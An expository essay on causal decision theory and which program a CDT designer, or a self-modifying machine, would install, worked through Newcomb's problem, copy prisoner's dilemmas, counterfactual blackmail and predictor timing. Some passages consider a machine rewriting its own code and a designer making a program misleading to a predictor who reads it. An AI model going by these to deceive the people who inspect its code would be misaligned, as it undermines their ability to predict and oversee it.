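# What a causal decision theorist would program into an artificial agent

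## Newcomb's problem, causal expected utility, and choosing a program instead of an act

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the option with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the option cannot influence. Its older rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), ranks options by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen them. The two theories agree about most decisions but disagree when somebody forecasts what the agent will do and acts on the forecast. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, a choice between taking one box and taking two. Causal decision theorists take both boxes and mostly get a thousand dollars, while people who take one box mostly get a million.

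A causal decision theorist may instead write a program for a machine that will face the boxes in her place. She judges writing the program, like any other act, by its effects, which may include the prediction. Son-of-CDT is the program that a CDT reasoner would install if it could install any program. It takes one box when the prediction depends on the installed program, and both boxes when the prediction rests on earlier information. The designer may also be the machine itself. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked what a CDT machine with access to its own code would turn itself into, because they wanted to know whether programmers could leave a machine to improve its own decision procedure.

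### The boxes

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) brought it into philosophy. An agent stands before two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He has since left. She knows all of this except his forecast, and she wants as much money as possible.

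| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The lower row pays $1,000 more in either column, so decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who helped fill the boxes and knows what the opaque one contains. Whether it is empty or full, the friend will advise taking both boxes to get the extra $1,000. So the agent already knows what a fully informed adviser would tell her, and she can follow the advice without asking for it.

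Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the act has no influence on which state of the world is actual. A student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he passes or fails is mistaken, because studying makes passing more likely. Newcomb's agent does not make this mistake, because nothing she does now can change what is in the box.

One-boxers ask why two-boxers are not rich if two-boxing is rational. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answered that two-boxers never had a million to choose. Their opaque boxes were empty when they arrived, because the predictor reserves his money for people he expects to choose irrationally. Lewis did not think this reply should move a committed one-boxer, though. He tried to construct a mirror-image case, with a predictor who rewards whatever EDT counts as irrational, but found that the story contradicts itself, and he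 called the result a standoff. Once the agent believes that a certain choice attracts the million, making that choice is good news, so EDT favours it.

### Two ways of weighting the same outcomes

Both theories score an act by a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and they disagree about the weights. The literature contains several causal formulas, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets side by side and which give the same verdict on Newcomb's problem. Lewis's is the simplest:

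*EU*<sub>causal</sub>(*A*) = Σ<sub>K</sub> *P*(*K*) × *U*(*A* and *K*)

Here *A* is the act, and *K* runs over states of the world that lie outside the agent's influence, exactly one of which is true. (Strictly, each *K* is a full hypothesis about how the things she cares about depend on what she does now.) *U*(*A* and *K*) is the utility of doing *A* if *K* holds. *P*(*K*) is her probability for *K*, and the same *P*(*K*) goes into the sum for every act. The evidential formula replaces it with a conditional probability:

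*EU*<sub>evidential</sub>(*A*) = Σ<sub>S</sub> *P*(*S* | *A*) × *U*(*A* and *S*)

where *P*(*S* | *A*), the probability of state *S* given act *A*, equals *P*(*S* and *A*) / *P*(*A*). These weights change with the act under consideration.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, and let a dollar be worth one unit of utility. The evidential sums are:

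- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT therefore favours one box by a wide margin. For the causal sums, write *q* for the agent's probability that the opaque box is full:

- One box: 1,000,000*q*
- Both boxes: 1,001,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

The causal expected utility of two-boxing is exactly 1,000 higher whatever the value of *q*, so no opinion she holds about the predictor or herself reverses the order. The predictor's accuracy still affects how much she expects to get. If her probability that she will take one box is *x*, then *q* = 0.99*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*). If she is sure that she will take both boxes, *q* = 0.01, and she compares 10,000 for one-boxing with 11,000 for two-boxing. If she is sure that she will take one box, *q* = 0.99, and the figures are 990,000 and 991,000.

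The restriction on *K* is easy to overlook, but ignoring it can change the answer. Suppose someone applies the causal formula to the states "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The formula then gives 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, which is the evidential answer. This is a mistake because the agent can influence whether the forecast is right. If the box is full, she makes the forecast right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. *K* must be something she cannot influence, such as the content of the box.

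Causal and evidential decision theory disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance. If its accuracy is *a* for both choices, the evidential expected values are 1,000,000*a* for one box and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*a* for both, so EDT favours one box when *a* exceeds 0.5005. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) gives this threshold. Causal decision theorists think the evidential result comes from confusing signs with causes, or in Lewis's phrase, from "managing the news".

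### Cutting an arrow

A causal graph shows the same disagreement as a picture. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that it directly affects. For Newcomb's problem a small one is enough:

```
agent's earlier state ---> prediction ---> opaque box ---> payoff
          |                                                  ^
          +--------------------> act ------------------------+
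```

The agent's earlier state (her brain last night, or a machine's code) shapes both the prediction and her later act, which is why the two match so often although neither causes the other.

Soares and Fallenstein formalise CDT with a method that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed for such graphs. To evaluate an act, one deletes every arrow leading into its node, sets the node to that act, and traces the effects along the remaining arrows. Pearl calls this an *intervention*. In the graph above, intervening on the act deletes the arrow from the earlier state. The act then affects only the payoff, and the probability that the box is full does not change. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* describes the procedure without graphs. One takes the universe as it will be at the moment of the physical act, changes only the act, and runs the laws of physics forward.

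EDT keeps the evidential connection between the agent's choice and her earlier state. Taking one box is evidence about that state, and so about the forecast and the contents of the box, which raises the probability of a million. Some philosophers, most notably Ellery Eells, have argued that the choice often provides no such evidence. An agent who already knows the beliefs and desires that will produce her choice learns nothing more about the forecast by choosing, so for her EDT also favours taking both boxes. Critics reply that not every agent knows herself so well. Yudkowsky and Soares treat one-boxing as what EDT recommends in its standard formulation.

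The graph represents the act as a single node with clear boundaries. This weakness matters again when the agent is a machine, because a machine's act consists of many transistors switching, possibly on several computers at once. Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT has no rule for drawing the boundary around the act.

### Playing against an exact copy

The predictor can disappear from the story altogether. Soares and Fallenstein describe two identical deterministic agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each knows that the other is identical, and they cannot communicate. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect, and cares only about its own payoff, which comes first in each cell:

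| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the agent's probability that its copy cooperates. Intervening on the agent's own act doesn't change the copy's act, so *p* is the same in both expected utilities. Cooperating has an expected utility of 2*p*, and defecting has 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. The expected utility of defecting is higher by 1 for any *p*, so both CDT agents defect and each gets 1, whereas each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

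Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. He reasoned that the best conceivable way to predict a person is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and watch, and that a fellow prisoner who thinks as she does is such a replica. He also held that the "prediction" could happen during or after the choice without changing the problem, as long as the agent has no effect on the prediction.

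He accepted the consequence for the prisoners and thought it rational to defect however certain one is that the other will choose alike. Soares and Fallenstein find this hard to believe. Two of the four cells cannot occur, since identical deterministic programs with identical inputs give identical outputs, yet the causal sums give them weight. Their objection also applies when the copying is imperfect. Against an opponent who matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, cooperators average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defectors average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A causal decision theorist accepts these averages but replies, as with the boxes, that they reflect the kind of opponent each agent tends to meet, and that defecting yields 1 more against the opponent actually in the other room.

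Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories that turn the objection into a rule that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The family includes Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but anyone who asks what would follow if one showed a different sum should imagine the other changing too. An LDT agent facing its copy compares only the payoffs for mutual cooperation (2) and mutual defection (1), so it cooperates. In Newcomb's problem it takes one box, even though the predictor has already left. LDT is less developed than CDT. Soares and Fallenstein conceded in 2014 that there was no fully satisfactory formal account of what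 would be true if an algorithm gave an output that it does not in fact give.

### Choosing before the forecast

CDT agents do badly in these examples because they choose an *act* when they can no longer affect the forecast or the copy. A *program*, also called a policy, is a rule that specifies what the agent will do in every situation it may meet. *Installation* means that, at a definite time, a program is put into a new agent or an agent replaces its own program.

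Installing a program is itself an act, so a causal decision theorist evaluates it using only the formula above, but different things belong in *K*. Somebody reaching for the boxes cannot influence what the opaque box contains, but somebody who installed a program last week may have influenced it, if the predictor then read that program and filled the box accordingly. In the graph, installation is an intervention on the leftmost node, which has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction.

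Yudkowsky and Soares retell a thought experiment that compares Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. A CDT agent is offered two binding commitments. One makes her take a single box and takes effect before the predictor makes his forecast. The other makes her give up smoking and takes effect before any cancer spreads. Both commitments correlate with good outcomes, but only the first helps to cause one. She eagerly accepts the first because it gives her a much better chance of getting the million, and refuses the second because it can't change whether she has the lesion.

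Copying works the same way. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent who can rewrite itself before it is copied will choose to become a cooperator, because the copy will then be a cooperator too. If the agent's first chance to rewrite itself comes after the copying, it keeps its defecting program.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a rational person might cultivate a disposition to take one box, but holds that taking one box is still irrational. On the causal view these claims are consistent, because they concern different options available at different times. The first option is a little unrealistic for a human being, who can resolve today to leave the thousand tomorrow and then reconsider with the money in front of her. CDT evaluates only what is under the agent's direct control at the time, and her conduct tomorrow isn't. If a machine runs its program as written,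 however, its designer can settle today what it will do tomorrow by choosing which program to install.

"Before the forecast" is still imprecise, for the reason Lewis gave about timing. A predictor may announce his forecast long after the program is installed but base it entirely on an older version of the code, or on what he knows about the designer. The new program then has no more effect on the contents of the opaque box than the agent's choice of boxes does.

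## Calculating which program to install

The causal formula can put a dollar value on each program that a designer might install.

### The designer's sum

Suppose the predictor reads the machine's program after she installs it and fills the boxes according to what he reads. He forecasts the program's choice correctly with probability *r*, whatever the program is. The content of the opaque box now depends on what she installs, so it can no longer serve as *K*. She can instead use the states "he reads the program correctly" and "he misreads it", with probabilities *r* and 1 − *r*, because his skill as a reader doesn't depend on what she installs.

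Using these states would be a mistake for someone at the filled boxes, but the designer acts while there is no forecast yet. She decides what the predictor will read, but not how well he reads it. Her sums are:

- One-box program: *r* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × 0 = 1,000,000*r*
- Two-box program: *r* × 1,000 + (1 − *r*) × 1,001,000 = 1,000,000(1 − *r*) + 1,000

The one-box program is worth more once *r* exceeds 0.5005. At *r* = 0.99 it is worth $990,000, against $11,000 for the two-box program.

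Applying EDT to the person at the boxes produces the same figures, and Lewis gave the same threshold, but here both come from a causal calculation. The program causes the forecast, so the probability of a full box given the program equals the probability that installing the program would produce a full box. A designer who followed EDT would therefore install the same program. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also reaches the $11,000, by assuming that a CDT agent is certain to two-box and averaging over the predictor's successes and failures. A designer views her machine in much the same way, as something whose behaviour someone else will forecast.

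The one-box program has the higher expected payoff only if *r* exceeds 1/2 + *m*/(2*M*), where *M* is the amount the opaque box may hold and *m* is the amount in the transparent one. If *M* is $1,000,000 and *m* is $500,000, the predictor must be right more than 75% of the time. The calculation also assumes that he reads every program equally well. A causal designer chooses one-boxing only for its expected payoff, so she would install a two-box program instead if she could make it misleading enough. With $1,000 in the transparent box, a predictor who is otherwise 99% accurate would have to mistake it for a one-boxer more than 98.9% of the time.

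If the predictor filled the boxes before the installation, the designer cannot influence what is in the opaque box, so its content goes back into *K*. Her calculation is then the same as that of the person choosing at the boxes, and the two-box program is worth exactly $1,000 more than the one-box program, however likely the opaque box is to be full.

A designer may not know which of these situations her machine will meet. Let *s* be her probability that the predictor will read the installed program, and suppose that the machine has to behave the same way in either case. The one-box program is then better when *s*(2*r* − 1) exceeds 0.001. With *r* = 0.99, *s* only has to exceed about 1 in 980, because she gives up only $1,000 and may gain a million. If the machine will be able to find out how the predictor made his forecast, she can instead install a program that takes one box if he read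 the program and both boxes if he filled them beforehand.

At *r* = 0.99 the two programs differ by $979,000, so a designer whose machine would otherwise take both boxes should pay up to that amount to change its program. Soares and Fallenstein credit a 2004 paper by Simon Burgess with explaining why CDT recommends paying for opportunities to precommit. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the same paper for their comparison of a commitment to one-box with a commitment to give up smoking. Burgess divides Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the predictor gets the information he will use. Johnson (2025), in the slides *Newcomb's Paradox*, quotes Burgess's advice to commit to one-boxing in the first stage and take both boxes in the second.

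Few people dispute the first half of this advice. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who writes about decision theory, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so, where committing means effectively turning one's future self into an automaton that is sure to take one box. His students used the benefits of committing to argue for one-boxing itself, and many of them came to agree that the same reasoning supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. Under CDT, the benefits of committing to one-box are not a reason to one-box without a commitment. Someone who builds machines, though, is literally making an automaton, and the commitment is the only decision she has to make.

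*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses the term *ex ante* for this earlier point of view. A policy is *ex ante* optimal if the agent would have wanted to commit to it at some earlier time, real or hypothetical. One-boxing is the *ex ante* optimal policy in Newcomb's problem, even for an agent who never had a chance to commit. CDT recommends installing a one-boxing program only if the earlier time is real and somebody can install the program then.

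### Programs that respond to what the machine sees

A program can make the machine's choice depend on its observations. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, which *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) takes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. The machine sees whether the million is there before it chooses. CDT recommends taking both boxes either way. So does EDT, because the machine has already seen the contents and its choice gives no further evidence about them. The predictor foresees that a machine following either theory will take both boxes, so it usually leaves the large box empty.

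*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calculates that a CDT or EDT agent in this problem can expect to win $11,000 if the predictor is 99% accurate. If the agent can commit beforehand to taking one box whenever it sees the million, its expected winnings rise to $990,010. With probability 0.99, the predictor foresees what the agent will do and fills the box, and the agent collects $1,000,000. With probability 0.01, he gets it wrong and leaves the box empty. The commitment doesn't cover that case, so the agent takes both boxes and collects $1,000. A program that took one box regardless would get nothing when the predictor erred, so its expected winnings would be $10 lower.

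The better program therefore tells the machine to leave the visible $1,000 behind, even though the machine would keep the million beside it either way. By causal standards, following the instruction at that point only loses the machine $1,000, because the benefit came earlier, when the predictor read the program.

Soares and Fallenstein's *Counterfactual Blackmail* has the same structure, with a threat in place of a gift. A machine has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher known for his honesty acquires its source code, which lets him predict its behaviour perfectly. He also has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the machine at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for 24 hours, and the machine can stop it only by wiring him $100 million in that time. He is very risk-averse, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure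 that the machine will pay.

Once the machine has proof that the virus is out, it loses $100 million if it pays and at least $150 million if it refuses, so CDT recommends paying. The researcher can work this out from a CDT machine's code, so he releases the virus and collects the money.

A designer who chooses the program before the researcher acquires the code faces different options:

| Program | What the researcher does | Machine's loss |
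|---|---|---|
| Pay if the virus is out | Releases it | $100 million |
| Refuse if the virus is out | Keeps it to himself | $0 |

Here CDT recommends the second program. So under CDT, a machine being blackmailed should pay, but anyone building a machine that may face blackmail should build one that refuses. These recommendations are consistent because the researcher has already decided to release the virus by the time the machine chooses, while the designer's choice of program can still affect that decision.

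The argument doesn't require perfect prediction. Let *d* be the probability that the researcher attacks a machine that would pay, and *e* the probability that he attacks one that would refuse. If the damage is exactly $150 million, the paying program loses 100*d* million dollars on average and the refusing program loses 150*e* million. Refusing is better as long as *e* is less than two-thirds of *d*. If he would attack both kinds of machine equally often, perhaps because he works from an older copy of the code, the paying program is better.

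If the researcher mistakenly attacks a machine that runs the refusing program, the machine will refuse as instructed and lose $50 million more than it had to. The designer accepts this risk because her program prevents other attacks. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the researcher never makes this mistake, so the instruction to refuse protects the machine, which never has to carry it out.

### Before and after the copying

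In these examples the designer has one chance to choose a program. Soares and Fallenstein also give a machine two chances, before and after someone copies it, and ask what CDT recommends each time. The game is the prisoner's dilemma from before, in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The events run in this order:

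- *t* = 1: a CDT machine has an opportunity to rewrite its program.
- *t* = 2: someone copies the machine.
- *t* = 3: each of the two machines has an opportunity to rewrite its program.
- *t* = 4: the two machines play one round against each other.

At *t* = 1 only one machine exists, and both players will start with whatever program it holds when it is copied. If it keeps CDT, both players will defect and it will get 1. If it installs a program that cooperates with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so CDT recommends installing that program.

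The machine can't do better at *t* = 1 by installing a program designed to exploit the copy, because the copy will run the same program. Suppose the new program cooperates with probability *c*, and the two machines randomize independently. The expected payoff is 2*c*² + 3*c*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)², which simplifies to 1 + *c*. This is highest when *c* = 1, so that both machines always cooperate.

To secure the payoff of 2, the machine must install a program that also keeps it from rewriting itself again at *t* = 3. Suppose the program told the machine to cooperate at *t* = 4 but left decisions about rewriting to CDT. Each machine would then reason at *t* = 3 that its opponent was going to cooperate, and that rewriting itself to defect would raise its payoff from 2 to 3. Both would rewrite themselves, and both would get 1.

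Now suppose that the machine did nothing at *t* = 1, and two CDT machines arrive at *t* = 3. Let *p* be one machine's probability that the other will cooperate, which is again the same whatever it does itself:

| Opportunity | Cooperating program | Defecting program |
|---|---|---|
| *t* = 1, before the copying | 2 | 1 |
| *t* = 3, after the copying | 2*p* | 2*p* + 1 |

At *t* = 3 the defecting program is worth 1 more for any *p*, so CDT recommends keeping it. Neither machine changes its program, and each ends with 1.

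Soares and Fallenstein's objection to defecting against a copy applies here too, because if either machine rewrites itself, the other will as well. But if a programmer can change one machine's code after the copying and before the game, they agree with CDT that she should make it defect, because the other machine stays as it was.

The machine has the same preferences at *t* = 1 and *t* = 3 and maximises expected utility both times, yet it gets opposite advice. Soares and Fallenstein infer that preferences and the rule of maximising expected utility are not enough to determine which action is best. That also requires a method for working out what would happen if the agent took each option. They call the preferences together with this method an *optimization target*.

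Under CDT, the method depends on when the agent applies it. At *t* = 1, the copy's behaviour is among the effects of the machine's choice, but at *t* = 3 it belongs to *K*, and the machine holds it fixed. The optimization target has changed, even though the machine's goals are the same and it has made no calculation error. Soares and Fallenstein call this change *drift*.

A CDT machine can predict the drift. It expects its later self to choose correctly by the standard of *t* = 3 and get a payoff of 1, when choosing by the standard of *t* = 1 would have yielded 2. Installing the cooperating program prevents this, so the machine should be willing to give up anything less than one unit of payoff for the chance to install it. Whether the drift discredits CDT is a separate dispute.

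### The program that CDT selects at a given time

Soares and Fallenstein generalise from these cases. If an agent can install any program at time *t*, CDT recommends one that will always choose what would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at *t*. In the notation used so far, CDT selects the program π with the highest value of

*EU*<sub>t</sub>(π) = Σ<sub>K</sub> *P*<sub>t</sub>(*K*) × *U*(installing π at *t*, and *K*)

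where *K* now runs over states that an installation at *t* cannot influence, and *P*<sub>t</sub> gives the designer's probabilities at that time. After installation, the machine doesn't draw up a new list of things beyond its influence each time it has to act. It does whatever π prescribes for the situation it is in.

The machine can still learn, because its program can have it sell a share when bad news arrives or take an umbrella when it rains. Soares and Fallenstein call choosing among such assignments of actions to observations *policy selection*. They note that it usually leads to the same actions as choosing the best action given what one has observed. The two methods lead to different actions when somebody responds to the assignment as a whole, as the blackmailer does when he asks what the machine would do if it saw the virus.

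By the designer's estimate at *t*, the best program she can install is at least as good as continuing with CDT, because "Do whatever CDT recommends at each moment" is one of her options. If nobody will copy, read or predict the machine, and its later choices will not work against each other, she may have no reason to replace CDT.

One could instead build policy selection into the theory, so that the agent doesn't need to install a new program. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant of CDT in which the agent compares policies that assign an action to each possible observation, picks the best policy, and takes the action it assigns to the present observation. An agent using this variant refuses to pay even after the virus is released, without having rewritten itself. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* separates two changes that this requires. The agent must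 choose a decision rule instead of a single decision, and it must stop conditioning on what it has observed when it evaluates the rules. If it made only the first change, it would evaluate its rules for handling blackmail given that the virus had already been released, and paying would still look better.

Soares and Fallenstein admit that nobody could build an agent that follows CDT exactly, since it would need complete knowledge of the world and would have to evaluate every possible action. The selected program is similarly idealized. They expect it to score well on all Newcomb-like problems that begin after *t*, but to keep doing badly on those that began earlier.

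### Theories that recommend other theories

Brian Skyrms raised the question behind these calculations in 1982. In a passage that Meacham quotes, Skyrms calls a sequence of decision problems a "world" and points out that choosing a decision theory for a world is also a decision problem. One can apply a general enough theory to that problem, and it may recommend itself for some worlds and a conflicting theory for others. Skyrms calls a theory *self-recommending* for the worlds where it recommends itself. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) defines the term in much the same way, as a theory that permits choosing itself when applied to the choice of a decision theory. He criticizes many alternatives to expected utility theory for failing this test.

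Meacham makes the definition of self-recommendation precise. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her current probabilities, her utilities and the acts available to her. Given certain probabilities and utilities, a theory is self-recommending if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the theory ranks best.

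Some failures of this test are not evidence against the theory. Meacham describes an agent who knows that a coin landed heads but will forget it before she can bet. She would rank always betting on heads above following her theory, because she will have worse information when she applies the theory. An agent who cares about happiness today but expects to care only about money later would also prefer that her later self not act on its new preferences. Meacham sets such cases aside by considering only agents who update their beliefs properly, keep the same utilities, and are practically certain to follow their theory.

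Neither CDT nor EDT passes the test even for these agents. EDT fails it in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where it ranks a strategy of taking one box above what its followers do. To show that CDT fails, Meacham uses *Satan's Apple*, from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve within two minutes, making each offer in half the time of the last. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her.

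Eve believes that her choice about each piece has no influence on her other choices. She loses 10 only if she accepts infinitely many pieces, and accepting or refusing a single piece can't change whether she does, so CDT recommends accepting every time. She eats the whole apple, which is worth 1, and loses 10, leaving her at −9. Accepting the first hundred pieces and refusing the rest would have brought her almost 1. Nobody predicts or copies Eve in this story, so CDT can recommend a different program even when no one will read it, because choices that are each best individually can add up to a bad plan.

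Eve could avoid the disaster if she could bind herself. Meacham models binding by adding an option for each comprehensive strategy that takes the agent directly to the outcome the strategy would have produced. CDT then permits Eve to bind herself to taking some finite number of pieces. A designer has such options if her machine will run its program as written.

Meacham finds that both theories become self-recommending for agents who can always bind themselves, while Soares and Fallenstein take the machine that rewrites itself at *t* = 1 to show that CDT is not self-recommending. They reach different conclusions because they consider different parts of the agent's behaviour. On Meacham's definition, an agent who binds herself because CDT recommends it is following CDT in doing so, and her whole course of conduct is as good as any other by CDT's standards. Soares and Fallenstein look at the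 program that makes the machine's decisions after the rewrite, and that program is no longer CDT.

Meacham proposes a rule called *cohesive decision theory* for agents who cannot bind themselves. It scores each comprehensive strategy by its expected utility according to the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present situation, as if she had bound herself to that strategy at the start. The causal version comes close to the program that CDT would have selected at the beginning of the agent's existence, although no program is ever installed.

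He concedes that the rule has strange consequences of its own. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to give in and drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so under the rule she should go. This example is less of a problem for a designer, who can rule out such a lapse by building a machine that cannot depart from its program.

Even an unlimited power to bind oneself does not help against every predictor. Meacham imagines a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent could not influence that prediction even by binding herself in the first moment of her life, so she takes both boxes and gets only a thousand dollars.

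## Which predictions fall before the cutoff and which after

Nothing an agent installs can affect a prediction made before she was born. Other cases are harder to classify, because a predictor may collect his information, make his forecast and fill the boxes at three different times. Whether Son-of-CDT takes one box or both depends on where the predictor's information came from, not on when he makes the forecast.

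Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates this with a CDT agent that gains the power to rewrite its own code at 7am. At 9am a predictor forecasts how many boxes the agent will take. At 7am, the agent wants its later self to take one box if the forecast is based on a scan of the agent from 8am, but both boxes if the scan is from 6am.

The predictor knows just as much in the second story. From the 6am scan he can work out that the agent will rewrite itself at 7am and what it will become, so he expects to face the same 9am program either way. The difference is that if the agent had chosen differently at 7am, the 8am scan would have shown a different program, while the 6am scan would have been the same.

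### The causal test

Let *F* be the predictor's forecast and do(π) an intervention, in Pearl's sense, that installs program π. A prediction falls *after the cutoff* if *P*(*F* | do(π)) differs between programs that the designer could install, and *before the cutoff* if it is the same for all of them.

The graphs for the two scans look like this:

```
Scan at 8am:

installation (7am) ---> new program ---> scan (8am) ---> forecast (9am)
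                             |
                             +---------> choice of boxes

Scan at 6am:

old program ---> scan (6am) ---> forecast (9am)
     |
     +---> installation (7am) ---> new program ---> choice of boxes
```

Intervening on the installation in the lower graph deletes the arrow from the old program to the installation, so no path leads from the installation to the forecast. The old program is still the reason the forecast usually comes true, but CDT does not count this accuracy as an effect of installing anything.

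*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) models an agent that acts many times. A hidden state *s* contains the facts about the agent that it cannot observe, and influences both its actions and what happens to it. The paper's CDT agent gives *s* the same probability whichever action it is evaluating. An old scan belongs with *s*, so a CDT agent cannot change a forecast that rests entirely on that scan, however many actions it takes before the predictor announces the result.

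A prediction falls after the cutoff only if it is made after the installation, at least if causes never work backwards. But some predictions made after the installation still fall before the cutoff. If a predictor one light-hour away fills the boxes half an hour after the installation, no signal from the new machine can have reached him. His forecast may be excellent, but he must have based it on older information, so his prediction falls before the cutoff.

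A causal path from the new machine to the predictor also isn't enough to put his prediction after the cutoff. The installation might prompt him to visit the machine at 8am, but if he reads only its serial number, which is the same whatever program it runs, his forecast would be the same for any program. The code can also affect his forecast without his looking at it. If he watches how the new machine behaves for a morning and forecasts from that, his prediction falls after the cutoff.

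The same test applies to copies. As the copying example showed, CDT selects a program that cooperates with clones made after the installation, but a clone's age is only a rough guide. If somebody made the clone at 6am but set it up to copy any program its twin installs, then installing a cooperating program makes the clone cooperate, so CDT recommends installing one.

### When an installation becomes final

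The definition assumes that installation happens at a definite time, but a programmer may take days over it. Installation should be dated from the moment when she makes the program final. Suppose she publishes a design on Monday, a predictor fills the boxes based on that design on Tuesday, and she loads the program on Wednesday. If she can still change the code on Wednesday, CDT recommends loading a program that takes both boxes, because the boxes have already been filled. A predictor who knows how she reasons will expect this and may ignore the design, so publishing a one-boxing design helps only if she can bind herself to it. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example in which a CDT agent may sign a binding contract, and it signs only if it can do so before the prediction.

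*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a predictor who relies on an agent's genes, which nobody can rewrite. Like Meacham's predictor, he can't be influenced by any commitment made after the agent's birth. If the agent could choose its own genes from an earlier standpoint, CDT would recommend genes that lead to one-boxing. So under CDT, the best policy to have committed to in advance depends on the moment of commitment and the predictor's method. With a machine, someone may actually be in a position to make the earlier choice. If a predictor forecasts from the model of chip inside the machine, a designer who chooses the chip may be able to influence him, while one who only loads software onto a finished machine cannot.

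### Four predictors

The test gives an answer for each of the following predictors, assuming a CDT machine that replaces its own program at 7am and has no other chance to influence them:

| Predictor's information | Boxes filled at | Effect of the installation on the forecast | Better choice to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code, read at 8am | 9am | Large, if he reads well | One box |
| Old code, read at 5am | 6am | None | Both boxes |
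| Old code, read at 6am, from which he infers the new program | 9am | None | Both boxes |
| Old code from 6am and new code from 8am | 9am | Depends on how he combines them | Depends on the size of the effect |

If the predictor reads the new code, the one-box program is worth $979,000 more at 99% accuracy, by the designer's calculation. If he filled the boxes at 6am, the two-box program is worth $1,000 more. Both results are as expected from the timing.

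The rule is stated in causal terms because of the predictor who reads the old code and infers its successor. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a CDT agent will produce a program that takes both boxes if the predictor examined the agent and used what he learned to predict that program. At 7am the opaque box is still empty, but the machine's probability that he will put the million in it at 9am is the same whichever program it installs. The two-box program is therefore worth $1,000 more, just as it is when the boxes are already filled.

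The machine is likely to do badly, because a predictor who understands CDT will foresee that it is about to install a program that takes both boxes from him. *q* is therefore low, and installing the one-box program would not raise it. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same reasoning to a blackmailer who holds a copy of a machine's original source code, because the machine cannot alter that copy afterwards.

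A prediction based on both old and new code may fall on either side of the cutoff. Suppose that installing the one-box program instead of the two-box program raises the probability that the opaque box is full by δ. The one-box program then gains an expected 1,000,000δ dollars through the forecast and gives up the $1,000 in the transparent box, so it is better whenever δ exceeds 0.001.

δ can be zero even if the predictor has read the new code. Suppose he fills the opaque box only if he considers one-boxing more likely than not. From the old code, he puts the odds at 99 to 1 that the machine will take both boxes. He then reads the new code with a method that is right 90% of the time. If the reading indicates one-boxing, the odds of one-boxing rise ninefold, from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99. He still expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty. Reading the new code can change his confidence but not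 whether he fills the box, so the machine should install a program that takes both boxes from him.

With a method that is right 99.9% of the time, a reading that indicates one-boxing multiplies the odds by 999 and brings them to 999 to 99, so he now fills the box. The probability that he does so is 0.999 if the machine installs the one-box program and 0.001 if it installs the two-box program, so δ is 0.998 and the one-box program is better by $997,000. CDT's answer changes because the new reading is now strong enough to outweigh what he learned from the old code, which is the same in both examples.

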